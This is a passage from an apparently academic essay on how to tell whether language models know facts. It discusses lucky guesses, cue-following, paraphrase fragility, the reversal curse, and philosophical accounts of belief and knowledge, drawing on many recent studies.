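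Using GPT-4.1-mini's own 75.9 percent as *g* would make *k* negative, meaning that name-reading alone could produce a score of 70 percent. The 75.9 percent figure may be too high for *g*, since the model may have recognised some of the people. Other evidence suggests that this ability does not come mainly from recognising people. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash was as accurate for people whose surnames are missing from the 2010 US census list, which are the names it is least likely to have memorised, as it was for others.

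Even with the right value of *g*, the formula estimates the share of lucky answers in a set but cannot identify them. If guesses succeed 60 percent of the time, 45 of the 70 correct answers are lucky, but a researcher cannot tell from the calculation whether the one about Jean Marais is among them.

Putting the Boardwalk score of 0.7 into the formula doesn't make sense either, because that score is a share of resamples, whereas *k* is a share of questions. The formula also assumes that a model always answers a known question correctly. If that were true, the two wrong bands alone would show that the model was guessing.

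### Removing the informative part of the question

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on the right information by deleting that information from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by hiding the subject of each sentence, so that "Steve Jobs was born in" no longer named a person. They compared BERT's distribution of answers with and without the subjects for 41 kinds of fact, and the correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of them.

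BERT seemed to do well partly because the five most frequent answers to each kind of question covered 48 percent of the standard test set. Cao and colleagues built another set in which every answer to a given kind of question appeared equally often, so the top five covered less than 8 percent. BERT still gave its five most frequent answers to 52 percent of the new questions, and its accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent. On the standard set, BERT correctly identified people's places of work 40 percent of the time with the wording "was born in", compared with 11 percent for "used to work in". This was because the cities BERT associates with births happened to match the answers in the test.

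Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to questions that combine two facts in *Hopping Too Late*. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two steps, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They also gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model produced Yoko Ono for either one, they dropped the question for that model, because the answer did not require both steps. This left between 70,334 and 74,056 of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. Questions that a model could not answer at all stayed in the set, because it also failed the shortened versions, so the 10 to 14 percent removed does not estimate the share of correct answers that were lucky.

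In *REALHOP*, a more recent test, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models passages containing all the facts needed for a multi-step question. When a model answered correctly, they deleted the evidence for one step at a time. Their main measure is the share of deletions that made the answer wrong, averaged over questions. In three standard question sets, this average was only 16.6 to 27.4 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy, so the drops that did occur were due to the missing evidence.

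In most cases, the models could still answer correctly without a fact that the question supposedly required. Those answers were not necessarily lucky, because a model may have used other evidence in the passages or remembered the answer from training, which is what a test of stored knowledge is meant to detect. Tao and colleagues blocked these alternatives by replacing the real names with invented ones and adding a complete but wrong path to another answer. On 790 rebuilt questions, deleting a piece of evidence prevented a right answer 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.4 percent for the originals.

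### Asking questions where the cue misleads

A tester can also keep the cue and choose questions where following it gives the wrong answer, like the one about Ceccaldi. If the model gave its Boardwalk answer because it associates Manchester with Oasis, it should also name Oasis when asked about a Manchester club where a different band made its debut.

Poerner and colleagues filtered out questions containing names that hinted at the answer. First they removed questions whose answer was part of the name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. Then they asked BERT which language, city or country it associated with each part of a person's name, and removed the question if the right answer was among its top three predictions. The accuracy of the smaller of the two BERT models they tested fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent, mostly because of the first filter.

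The original model's larger drop seems to come mostly from losing the clues in names, rather than from the remaining questions being harder. In one version of BERT, the researchers replaced each name with a vector, a list of numbers derived from the Wikipedia entry for that person or thing. This version couldn't use spelling, and its score fell only from 29.1 percent before the filtering to 28.2 percent after it.

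A single answer is harder to judge. The imaginary contestant may know that Marais spoke French, and guess from names only for less famous actors. A wrong answer about Ceccaldi gives us reason to suspect, but does not prove, that the contestant guessed about Marais.

A model can follow a misleading association even when it has the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both scientists, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. In their simplest example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The mention of relativity may still make the model more likely to choose Einstein.

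Error rates ranged from 2.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Hu and colleagues also asked separately about the facts needed to rule out one scientist and accept the other. Depending on the model and setting, 36 to 80 percent of the errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both of these correctly. When both scientists' profiles were in the prompt, no model erred more than 3.4 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models often had the facts but failed to use them. However, some of the correct separate answers may have been lucky guesses, because a model can answer a short factual question correctly without knowing the fact.

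Resampling did little to help detect these mistakes. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. It scored 0.53 at distinguishing Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from its right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hu and colleagues point out that the model is often confident when it makes such errors, so its answers differ too little to reveal them.

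The language of a question may also be a cue. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked models which country a person, place or festival came from. Several models placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not when asked in English. Across 13 languages, Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4 percent of the time when the question was in the language the researchers had paired with the correct country, and 9.9 percent otherwise.

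Aggarwal and colleagues interpret this as a failure to carry knowledge from one language to another. But a model that tended to guess Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic would produce the same pattern. Looking at the errors could separate the two explanations, because a model guessing from the language should name Saudi Arabia unusually often in its wrong answers in Arabic.

### Looking for guesses inside the network

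All these tests infer the cause of an answer from the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have tried to observe the cause more directly. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on a simple cue, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

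They then collected separate examples of recall, cue-following, guesswork and ordinary text that states no fact. For cue-following, they used invented people, about whom a model can have no stored facts. If the model still answered consistently and exactly one known bias could explain the answer, they counted it as cue-following. They counted an answer as guesswork if it changed across different wordings, and as recall if it was correct and consistent, concerned a well-known subject and showed no sign of a helpful cue.

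Their main technique, causal tracing, disrupts the network's processing of the subject's name and then restores one part of the network at a time to see which parts bring the answer back. For recall, the important parts were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Guessing depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and cue-following had no single decisive location. When the researchers mixed roughly equal numbers of the three, the average looked like recall, although about two-thirds of the examples were not recall. Earlier studies that averaged over all correct answers could therefore have missed many guesses.

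A small classifier given these measurements identified which of the four kinds an example belonged to 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent by chance. This is promising but falls well short of a test for lucky answers. All the cue-driven examples involved invented people, so the classifier may have learned to tell unfamiliar names from familiar ones. Invented people also have no real nationality, so the model could not have answered correctly about them. The classifier has not been tested on the harder case, in which the person is real and the model answers correctly only because of the name. The models, GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, are also old and small by current standards.

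To test whether a model answered a two-step question by combining two facts, researchers can look for an internal representation of the entity that links them, such as John Lennon. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a model that takes both steps builds this representation, while a model that takes a shortcut does not. Biran and colleagues searched for the linking entity in six models. They found it at the end of the phrase that identifies it in 46 to 75 percent of the questions the models answered correctly, but also in 41 to 78 percent of those they got wrong. Its presence is therefore weak evidence that a model combined the two facts. Its absence from many correct answers could mean that some shortcuts survived the filtering, or that the method failed to detect the entity.

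### Right answers with wrong explanations

Asking a model how it reached its answer is not a reliable check, because a right answer can come with a wrong explanation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models improve the settings of compilers and of machine-learning programs, and checked their explanations against measured changes in performance. In the task where the causes of success were mostly hidden, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. Correct explanations led by 30 points in the task where the causes were easier to observe. The 61-point difference between these results has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 33 to 91, and is based on only two tasks.

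As evidence, written reasoning has the same weakness. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) classifies multi-step answers, with one category for correct final answers that skip required steps and another for reasoning with false steps that may still end in the right answer. A false step is a reason to suspect luck but not proof of it, because a model, like a person, can recall a fact and then explain badly how it did so.

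### Accurate answers and apt ones

The philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between accurate and apt performances fits these cases. A performance is accurate if it achieves its aim, and apt if it is accurate because the performer is competent. In Sosa's example, one gust of wind blows an archer's well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back onto the target. The shot is skilful and accurate, but it is not apt because the skill does not explain the hit. For Sosa, knowledge in its basic form is apt belief. Smith's belief about the ten coins is also not apt, because Smith reasoned well but was right only by coincidence.

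This is one version of virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities or intellectual virtues of the knower. Fierro and colleagues use Linda Zagzebski's version, in which the virtues include being motivated by truth. They regard testing a language model for this as an open problem, though they count the filtering by Biran and colleagues as a step towards such a test. Sosa's version is easier to apply because it requires a reliable ability but not a good motive.

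Blind guesses fail Sosa's test. Answers based on lucky cues are harder to judge, because using a good statistical cue may itself be a competence. GPT-4.1-mini picked the right one of 99 nationalities about three times in four, and when it was wrong it often chose a country in the right region. Birdwatchers identify distant birds by outline and doctors recognise diseases by their typical signs, and when they are right, people usually say that they know the answer. Both methods sometimes fail, but an archer who sometimes misses still gets credit for the shots that hit. On this view, if a model says that Marais spoke French because it is good at inferring language from names, its answer is accurate through competence and therefore apt.

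The opposing view is that the model is competent at a different task. It can estimate what language someone called Jean Marais is likely to speak, but the question was about one particular man. That ability supports the answer "probably French", which is a weaker claim than "French". If reliability were enough for knowledge, a model that answered "American" for everyone in a set that is 95 percent American would know the nationality of every American in it, and few people would accept that. But this objection could also rule out a birdwatcher's knowledge of which bird they are seeing, since birdwatchers also rely on what is generally true of birds with a certain outline.

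The birdwatcher differs from the model that always says "American" partly because the birdwatcher responds to the individual bird and can notice when the outline is misleading. A model that relies on names does give different answers for different people, but it can keep relying on a name that is misleading. In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B was told that Li Wei lived in Russia and Sergey lived in China, and was then asked who lived in Russia. It replied that Li Wei was a Chinese name and that neither of them lived there. Someone who was good at judging from names would have stopped relying on them once the answer was in the prompt.

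## When the answer changes with the wording of the question

All ten resamples of the Boardwalk question use the same words, so the score of 0.7 applies only to that wording. If someone asked "Who made their live debut at the Boardwalk?", the model might name Oasis nine times in ten, or only twice. Each wording has its own true success rate, so a tester has to sample each wording separately.

A model shows paraphrase fragility when it answers a question correctly in one wording but incorrectly in another. Whether it counts as knowing the fact depends on how a researcher combines the results across wordings.

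### Some wording, the average or every wording

Let *W* be a set of questions that ask for the same fact in different words, and let p(w) be the model's true success rate on wording *w*. With a threshold τ, a researcher can say that the model knows the fact if:

- p(w) ≥ τ for at least one *w* in *W* (some wording)
- the mean of p(w) over *W* is at least τ (average)
- p(w) ≥ τ for every *w* in *W* (every wording)

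Suppose the model names Oasis at rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 under four wordings, and τ is 0.5. The fact is known under the some-wording rule and under the average rule, since the mean is 0.6, but the 0.2 rate makes it unknown under the every-wording rule.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, sorted facts by P(a|q), the probability that a model gives the right answer *a* to wording *q*. Their threshold, ε, is above 0.5, so an answer that passes is more likely than all its rivals put together. They define three categories:

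- prompt-agnostic knowledge: P(a|q) > ε for every wording
- unanswerable knowledge: P(a|q) < ε for every wording
- prompt-sensitive knowledge: everything else

The Boardwalk fact in the example is prompt-sensitive. Yin and colleagues place both prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts inside a model's "knowledge boundary", so they are applying the some-wording rule.

Nobody can try every wording, so researchers wrote a program that adjusts a question step by step to make the right answer more probable, with a penalty for changing the original meaning. Given one randomly chosen wording, a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters answered 23.7 percent of the questions in one test set correctly. It answered 50 percent correctly in at least one of the wordings supplied with the set, and 69.8 percent after the search. Such a search could put the answer into the prompt, so the researchers also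 ran it on false facts. In one set of these, the model produced the false answer only 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for a single ordinary wording.

This is good evidence that the search does not reveal the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model knew all the extra facts, because a model's general associations, such as the one between Manchester and Oasis, usually favour true answers over false ones.

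A tester can't try every possible wording, so no test can show that a model fails the some-wording rule or passes the every-wording rule. One correct answer is enough to pass the some-wording rule, and one wrong answer is enough to fail the every-wording rule. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore requires prompt-agnostic knowledge to hold only for the limited set of wordings available to a tester. Adding wordings to that set makes the some-wording rule easier to pass and the every-wording rule harder, so a result from two wordings is not comparable with a result from ten.

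### The WikiProfile test

WikiProfile, the set of 2,150 facts that Calderon and colleagues built, uses both extreme rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either task with the article's text, but as known only if the model passes all four questions without the text.

One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The two direct questions ask for the bassist, and the two reverse questions ask for the band. In each pair, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is more conversational, with "the three guys from Friends Again". Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions, and the researchers searched the web for other possible answers. If any question about a fact failed these checks, they dropped the fact.

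The tests covered 13 models, with and without intermediate reasoning ("thinking"). Each question has eight responses and passes if more than half of those that aren't refusals are correct, so one correct answer and seven refusals would be enough.

| Model (percent of facts) | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
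| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, recovered smaller shares.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited pages.

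Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the scoring rules. A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four questions, but it counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 80 percent on every prompt about a fact, and its samples are independent. It passes any one question, by getting at least five out of eight samples right, 94 percent of the time. It passes all four questions only 79 percent of the time (0.944⁴ ≈ 0.79), but passes at least one of the two encoding tasks more than 99 percent of the time. About one such fact in five would therefore count as encoded but not known, even though the model does equally well on every prompt.

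| True success rate on every prompt | Passes one question | Encoded (either of two tasks) | Known (all four questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 59% | 2% |
| 60% | 59% | 84% | 12% |
| 70% | 81% | 96% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | >99% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | >99% | 98% |

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the gap in the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with τ at 0.99, so that a single wrong answer meant failure, and these models still encoded nearly all the facts. Their success rates with the article must be close to 100 percent, so the lower rates without it reflect a real difference. The exact size of the gap still depends on requiring four passes in one case and one in the other.

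### Rewording a question without reversing it

The four questions differ in direction as well as wording. To isolate wording, Calderon and colleagues compared the formal and conversational versions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any of them. This doesn't show that phrasing hardly matters, because the tests compared overall success rates. As with changes of temperature, these can stay level while individual answers switch between right and wrong in both directions.

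Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked for this kind of cancellation. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical test sets, then discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. They tested 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama 3 models, one Qwen 2.5 model and six sizes of Qwen 3. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not change the answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more stable.

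Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording. Requiring a right answer to every wording lowered the scores much more:

| Model and test set | Original wording | Average of all wordings | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
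| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in their original wording. When paraphrases were included, the most common result was no longer correct for about 45 of these, but it was correct for about 46 questions that the model had not originally answered correctly. The overall score barely changed, although almost 9 percent of the questions had switched between correct and not correct. The model failed on at least one paraphrase of about a third of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

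The original result differed from the most common result on up to 23 percent of questions, a maximum reached by very small Qwen 3 models. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, tested on mathematics, all the differences were between right and wrong answers. About half the differences in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were between a wrong answer and an abstention. Larger models were more consistent, and reasoning before answering also improved consistency.

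Greedy decoding can make a small change in probability look like a large one. If rewording lowers the probability of "Oasis" from 51 to 49 percent and another band becomes more likely, the model goes from always answering "Oasis" to never answering it. Faghih and colleagues did not resample each wording, so their results show how often answers change but not how much the underlying success rates change.

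Sensitivity to wording matters less when the goal is only to rank models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 older models on five paraphrases of almost every question they took from six multiple-choice test sets. Scores fell, but the order of the models stayed fairly stable. Individual answers matter more in medicine. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that interpret pathology slides, yet changed 8 to 23 percent of their answers.

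### Searching for the worst wording

A few ordinary paraphrases may miss the wordings most likely to produce wrong answers. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find such wordings. In the main stage of training, the model earned a reward for a paraphrase only if a judge model found its meaning unchanged and a question-answering model then failed to give the exact answer. The researchers took questions that various models had answered correctly, generated five paraphrases of each, and counted how often at least one produced a wrong answer.

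With more than one paraphrase per question, GPT-5 lost 12 to 26 percent of its correct answers, depending on the test set and the paraphraser version. Some small models lost close to 90 percent. With only one paraphrase per question, GPT-5 lost 4.5 to 10 percent.

Some of these failures may not be false answers. In one published example, a model abstained, replying "unknown" instead of "Spanish". The highest figure for a small model, 90.3 percent, comes from a test set in which answers had to match the reference exactly, so a correct answer phrased differently after a rewording of the question could also count as a failure.

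The same researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these difficult paraphrases. On one test set, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3 to 35.4 percent. Whether the model knew more facts after fine-tuning therefore depends on whether knowing a fact requires a correct answer in every wording or in at least one.

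### When a paraphrase asks something else

A changed answer is evidence of fragility only if the new wording asks the same question and gives the same clues. The Boardwalk question, for instance, asks for a "famous" band. A paraphrase without this word still has Oasis as its answer, but it removes a clue that rules out most of the bands that ever played at the Boardwalk. A model might answer the paraphrase incorrectly because it had been relying on that clue.

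Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and these reviewers agreed with the automatic checks 92 to 98 percent of the time. But under the every-wording rule, one bad paraphrase can make a model fail a whole set. Agreement for SimpleQA was 96.9 percent. If the other 3.1 percent of paraphrases changed the question and were spread randomly, about 22 percent of sets of eight would contain at least one. Not every such paraphrase would cause a wrong answer, so bad paraphrases probably explain only part of GPT-4.1's drop from 38.3 to 25 percent. Filtering one of the mathematical sets more strictly did not change the overall pattern, though it lowered GPT-4.1's rate of changed results there from 3.1 to 2 percent.

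The worry is greater for Yu and colleagues, because their training rewards any paraphrase that the judge accepts and that produces an error, including one that subtly changes the question's meaning. The judge accepted 87 percent of the paraphrases when it saw one per question, while human annotators accepted 83 percent in a smaller sample. The difference is small, but any paraphrases that the judge wrongly accepted could be concentrated among those that produced errors.

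### Reversed questions

Reversing a question changes its answer as well as its wording. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B and asks for A, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2024.

Swapping the two names does not always produce a fair question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" need not follow from "A is B". Calderon and colleagues faced this problem with the film *There's Still Tomorrow*, which premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. The question "Which film premiered there?" would have several right answers, so the reverse question also names the director, which gives the model a clue that the direct question does not contain.

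Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent and both reverse questions for 74 percent. It passed all four for about 65 percent. If success in one direction had been unrelated to success in the other, the figure would have been about 61 percent, so answering in one direction was only a weak sign that GPT-5 could answer in the other.

This could mean that the model stores one fact but has trouble recalling it in one direction, or that it learns each direction separately. Calderon and colleagues favour the first explanation, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and can recognise an answer they cannot produce. But if the options include Oasis, the model can start from the band and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction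 it already learned. It can then answer correctly without having a link from the club to the band.

Training experiments fit better with the explanation that models learn each direction of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The methods worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the name it would later have to produce, and the researchers found little evidence that a single stored fact served both directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also traces the failures to word order in training. In its controlled tests, models understood inverse relations well, and training on facts in both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

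Requiring a model to answer in both directions may be too strict a test of knowledge, even if the two directions are separate. Many people who can say who wrote a novel would struggle to name that novel if they heard only the author's name, but few of us would conclude that they don't know who wrote it. A model's failure on the reverse question is better evidence about how it can use the fact than about whether it knows the fact.

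### Missing knowledge and blocked knowledge

If a model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, it may lack the fact and have got the right answer from a cue, or it may have the fact but fail to produce it in response to some wordings.

Faghih and colleagues take a right answer to at least one paraphrase as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, since a random guess at a question like the capital of France would rarely be right. This reasoning holds for blind guesses but not for educated ones. If a model's guesses were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of being right, it would answer at least one of nine wordings correctly 61 percent of the time.

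They also tried to release blocked knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more right answers on a subset of SimpleQA. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose only from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its wrong ones rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. It had mostly stopped abstaining, and only about one in ten of the additional answers was right. GPT-4.1 is a better example of blocked knowledge, because its right answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 percent and its wrong ones hardly changed.

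The strongest evidence for blocked knowledge comes from letting models think before they answer. Calderon and colleagues considered three ways thinking could help. It could produce more varied answers, one of which happens to be right, it could let the model work the answer out from other facts, or it could help the model recall the fact itself. More variety would make answers less consistent, but models trained to think became more consistent. Thinking also recovered less than 20 percent of the facts that these models had not encoded, a much smaller share than of the facts they had encoded.

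It is harder to rule out that the model inferred the answer instead of recalling it. A model could infer the link between the Boardwalk and Oasis through Manchester, and one that has encoded the Boardwalk fact probably also has more of the related facts, so inference would produce some of the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider recall the simpler explanation because each question asks for a single stated fact. That is reasonable for the strongest models as a group, but it does not establish whether any particular answer was recalled or inferred.

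Blocked recall has been compared to having a word on the tip of the tongue, when a person is sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) criticises loose use of this comparison, though it finds many words that models fail to produce but can recognise among alternatives. In four models, these outnumbered the words that the models could neither produce nor recognise by 10 to 1 in English and 4.3 to 1 in Chinese. The models' definitions were most accurate for words they could produce, less accurate for words they could only recognise, and least accurate for the rest. There may therefore be many cases of partial knowledge between a missing fact and a blocked one.

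The comparison with people also leaves out the feeling of having a word on the tip of your tongue. Someone trying to remember "Oasis" in this state usually notices that the name is missing, rejects wrong names, and recognises the right one with relief. WikiProfile does not test for anything like this. When a model fails one of its questions, most of the gradable responses simply give a wrong answer. A person who confidently said "Oasis" to one version of the question and "The Stone Roses" to another would not seem to have a word on the tip of their tongue, and a listener might wonder whether they had settled on an answer.

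## Whether a frequent answer is a belief, and why high probability falls short of knowledge

On the usual analysis, a model must believe an answer to know it. Seven correct resamples out of ten show that a model often produces the name Oasis. Whether it believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk depends on what could count as a belief in a language model.

A language model's belief might be a disposition to respond in ways that fit together, such as naming Oasis when asked about the club and refusing to bet on another band. It might also be an internal state that represents a claim as true and affects what the model writes, or just a high probability that the model gives to the claim.

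### Belief as a pattern of responses

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, three to ask how likely something was and thirteen to ask for a decision, such as whether to take a bet.

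They then fitted a statistical model in which a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, had to account for all 16 responses. For the most capable models, the number inferred from one kind of response ordered the other kind correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions depended more on whether the prompt described a bet or a cost. This is good evidence that the best models' responses fit together as a believer's would, although Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. Resampling the Boardwalk question ten times cannot provide this kind of evidence, because all ten answers are responses to the same prompt.

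It is also unclear whether the belief would belong to the model or to a single conversation, because a model that reasons before answering may reason differently in each resample. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the responses depended on which reasoning came before them. The score of 0.7, with seven resamples naming Oasis and two naming another band, might therefore come from one model that is fairly confident of Oasis or from nine conversations that each reached a firm view.

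A settled belief should also survive some pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested models available in October 2025 and February 2026. They found conversations in which the models gave up basic facts, or suspended judgment about them, without being given any contrary evidence. Some newer models held out for longer. Sokol and colleagues take these failures as evidence that the models did not hold the facts as core beliefs, meaning beliefs so central that people protect them even when they can't answer a challenge. This doesn't show that the models have no beliefs, since people also abandon things they believe.

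### Belief as an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. Economists can learn people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts. Language models can't be paid, but researchers can read and change their internal numerical values in a way they can't with a brain. They propose four standards for a belief-like state: it should be accurate, cohere with other such states, work the same way across different subjects, and be used by the model to produce its output.

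Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts text. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches the goal. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced people who can often tell what is true, and a model might likewise keep track of truth because doing so helps it predict text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also argues that attempts to debunk the idea that language models have minds fall short, often because they assume what they set out to show.

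Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues for tacit knowledge, an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies that is weaker than ordinary belief. Suppose a network completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or one internal mechanism might produce all the answers. Davies requires a shared mechanism for tacit knowledge. Resampling one sentence would not distinguish the two networks, but changing the mechanism behind one answer would. If the mechanism is shared, all the answers about the Eiffel Tower should change, and if each sentence was memorised separately, only that answer should.

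Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged. But other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the location of the shared mechanism is uncertain. Davies himself thought that such networks could not have tacit knowledge, because they do not represent the same thing identically in different contexts. Budding relaxes this requirement, arguing that similar representations are enough.

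Tacit knowledge would explain why a model can answer the Boardwalk question in many wordings, but tacit knowledge may not involve belief. A speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it, and uses the rule only when dealing with sentences. Beliefs have a wider range of uses. For example, someone who believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk can use that belief to plan a tour of Manchester or to correct a friend. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in a stronger sense.

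### Whether belief must aim at truth

A language model might carry information that people can use without having any beliefs of its own, just as tracks in the snow can show a person which animals have passed by even though the snow knows nothing. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) therefore find it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they know many facts and knowing something requires believing it.

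Hofweber and colleagues test for belief by asking whether truth is the standard for a model's internal states. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant. They argue that when a model has only been trained to predict text (pre-training), the sole job of its internal states is to predict that text well, so an inaccurate picture of the world would be no defect if it improved the predictions. They conclude that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world. If later training rewards truthful responses, truth can become part of what the internal states are for, and the states can become beliefs. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or choosing its training text for its truth, might have the same effect.

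On this view, the PaLM 2 model that Gekhman and colleagues used, which had no instruction training, may have had no beliefs even about questions it always answered correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply doesn't refute this, because Hofweber and colleagues already allow that a pre-trained model may track the truth in order to predict text. The two groups disagree about whether tracking the truth and using the result is enough for belief.

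On the stricter view, belief depends on the purpose of the training, so two models with identical parameters could differ in whether they have beliefs. This could happen if one developer chose its training text for being true and another happened to use the same text. That is an awkward consequence, since no test of the models' answers or internal states could show which one had beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that human raters reward what they think is true, which may not be connected closely enough to truth.

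### How often a model answers and how confident it is

The threshold that researchers apply to sampled accuracy resembles a philosophical principle that Richard Foley called the Lockean thesis. As *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) states it, it is rational to believe a statement φ if its probability for the believer is above some threshold λ:

P(φ) > λ

At the lowest thresholds, substituting sampled accuracy for P(φ) and τ for λ cannot make a "known" label mean that the model has a true belief. With τ at 0.1, a model that named five different bands twice each would believe five incompatible answers. Only a threshold of at least one half ensures that no more than one answer exceeds it.

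Even with a high threshold, how often a model gives an answer is different from how confident it is. Someone who is 70 percent confident that the band was Oasis would probably say "Oasis" every time you asked. A model that gives "Oasis" a probability of 0.7 would say it in about seven resamples out of ten at temperature 1, and in all ten with greedy decoding. Changing the temperature changes how often the model names Oasis without adding any evidence that Oasis is right.

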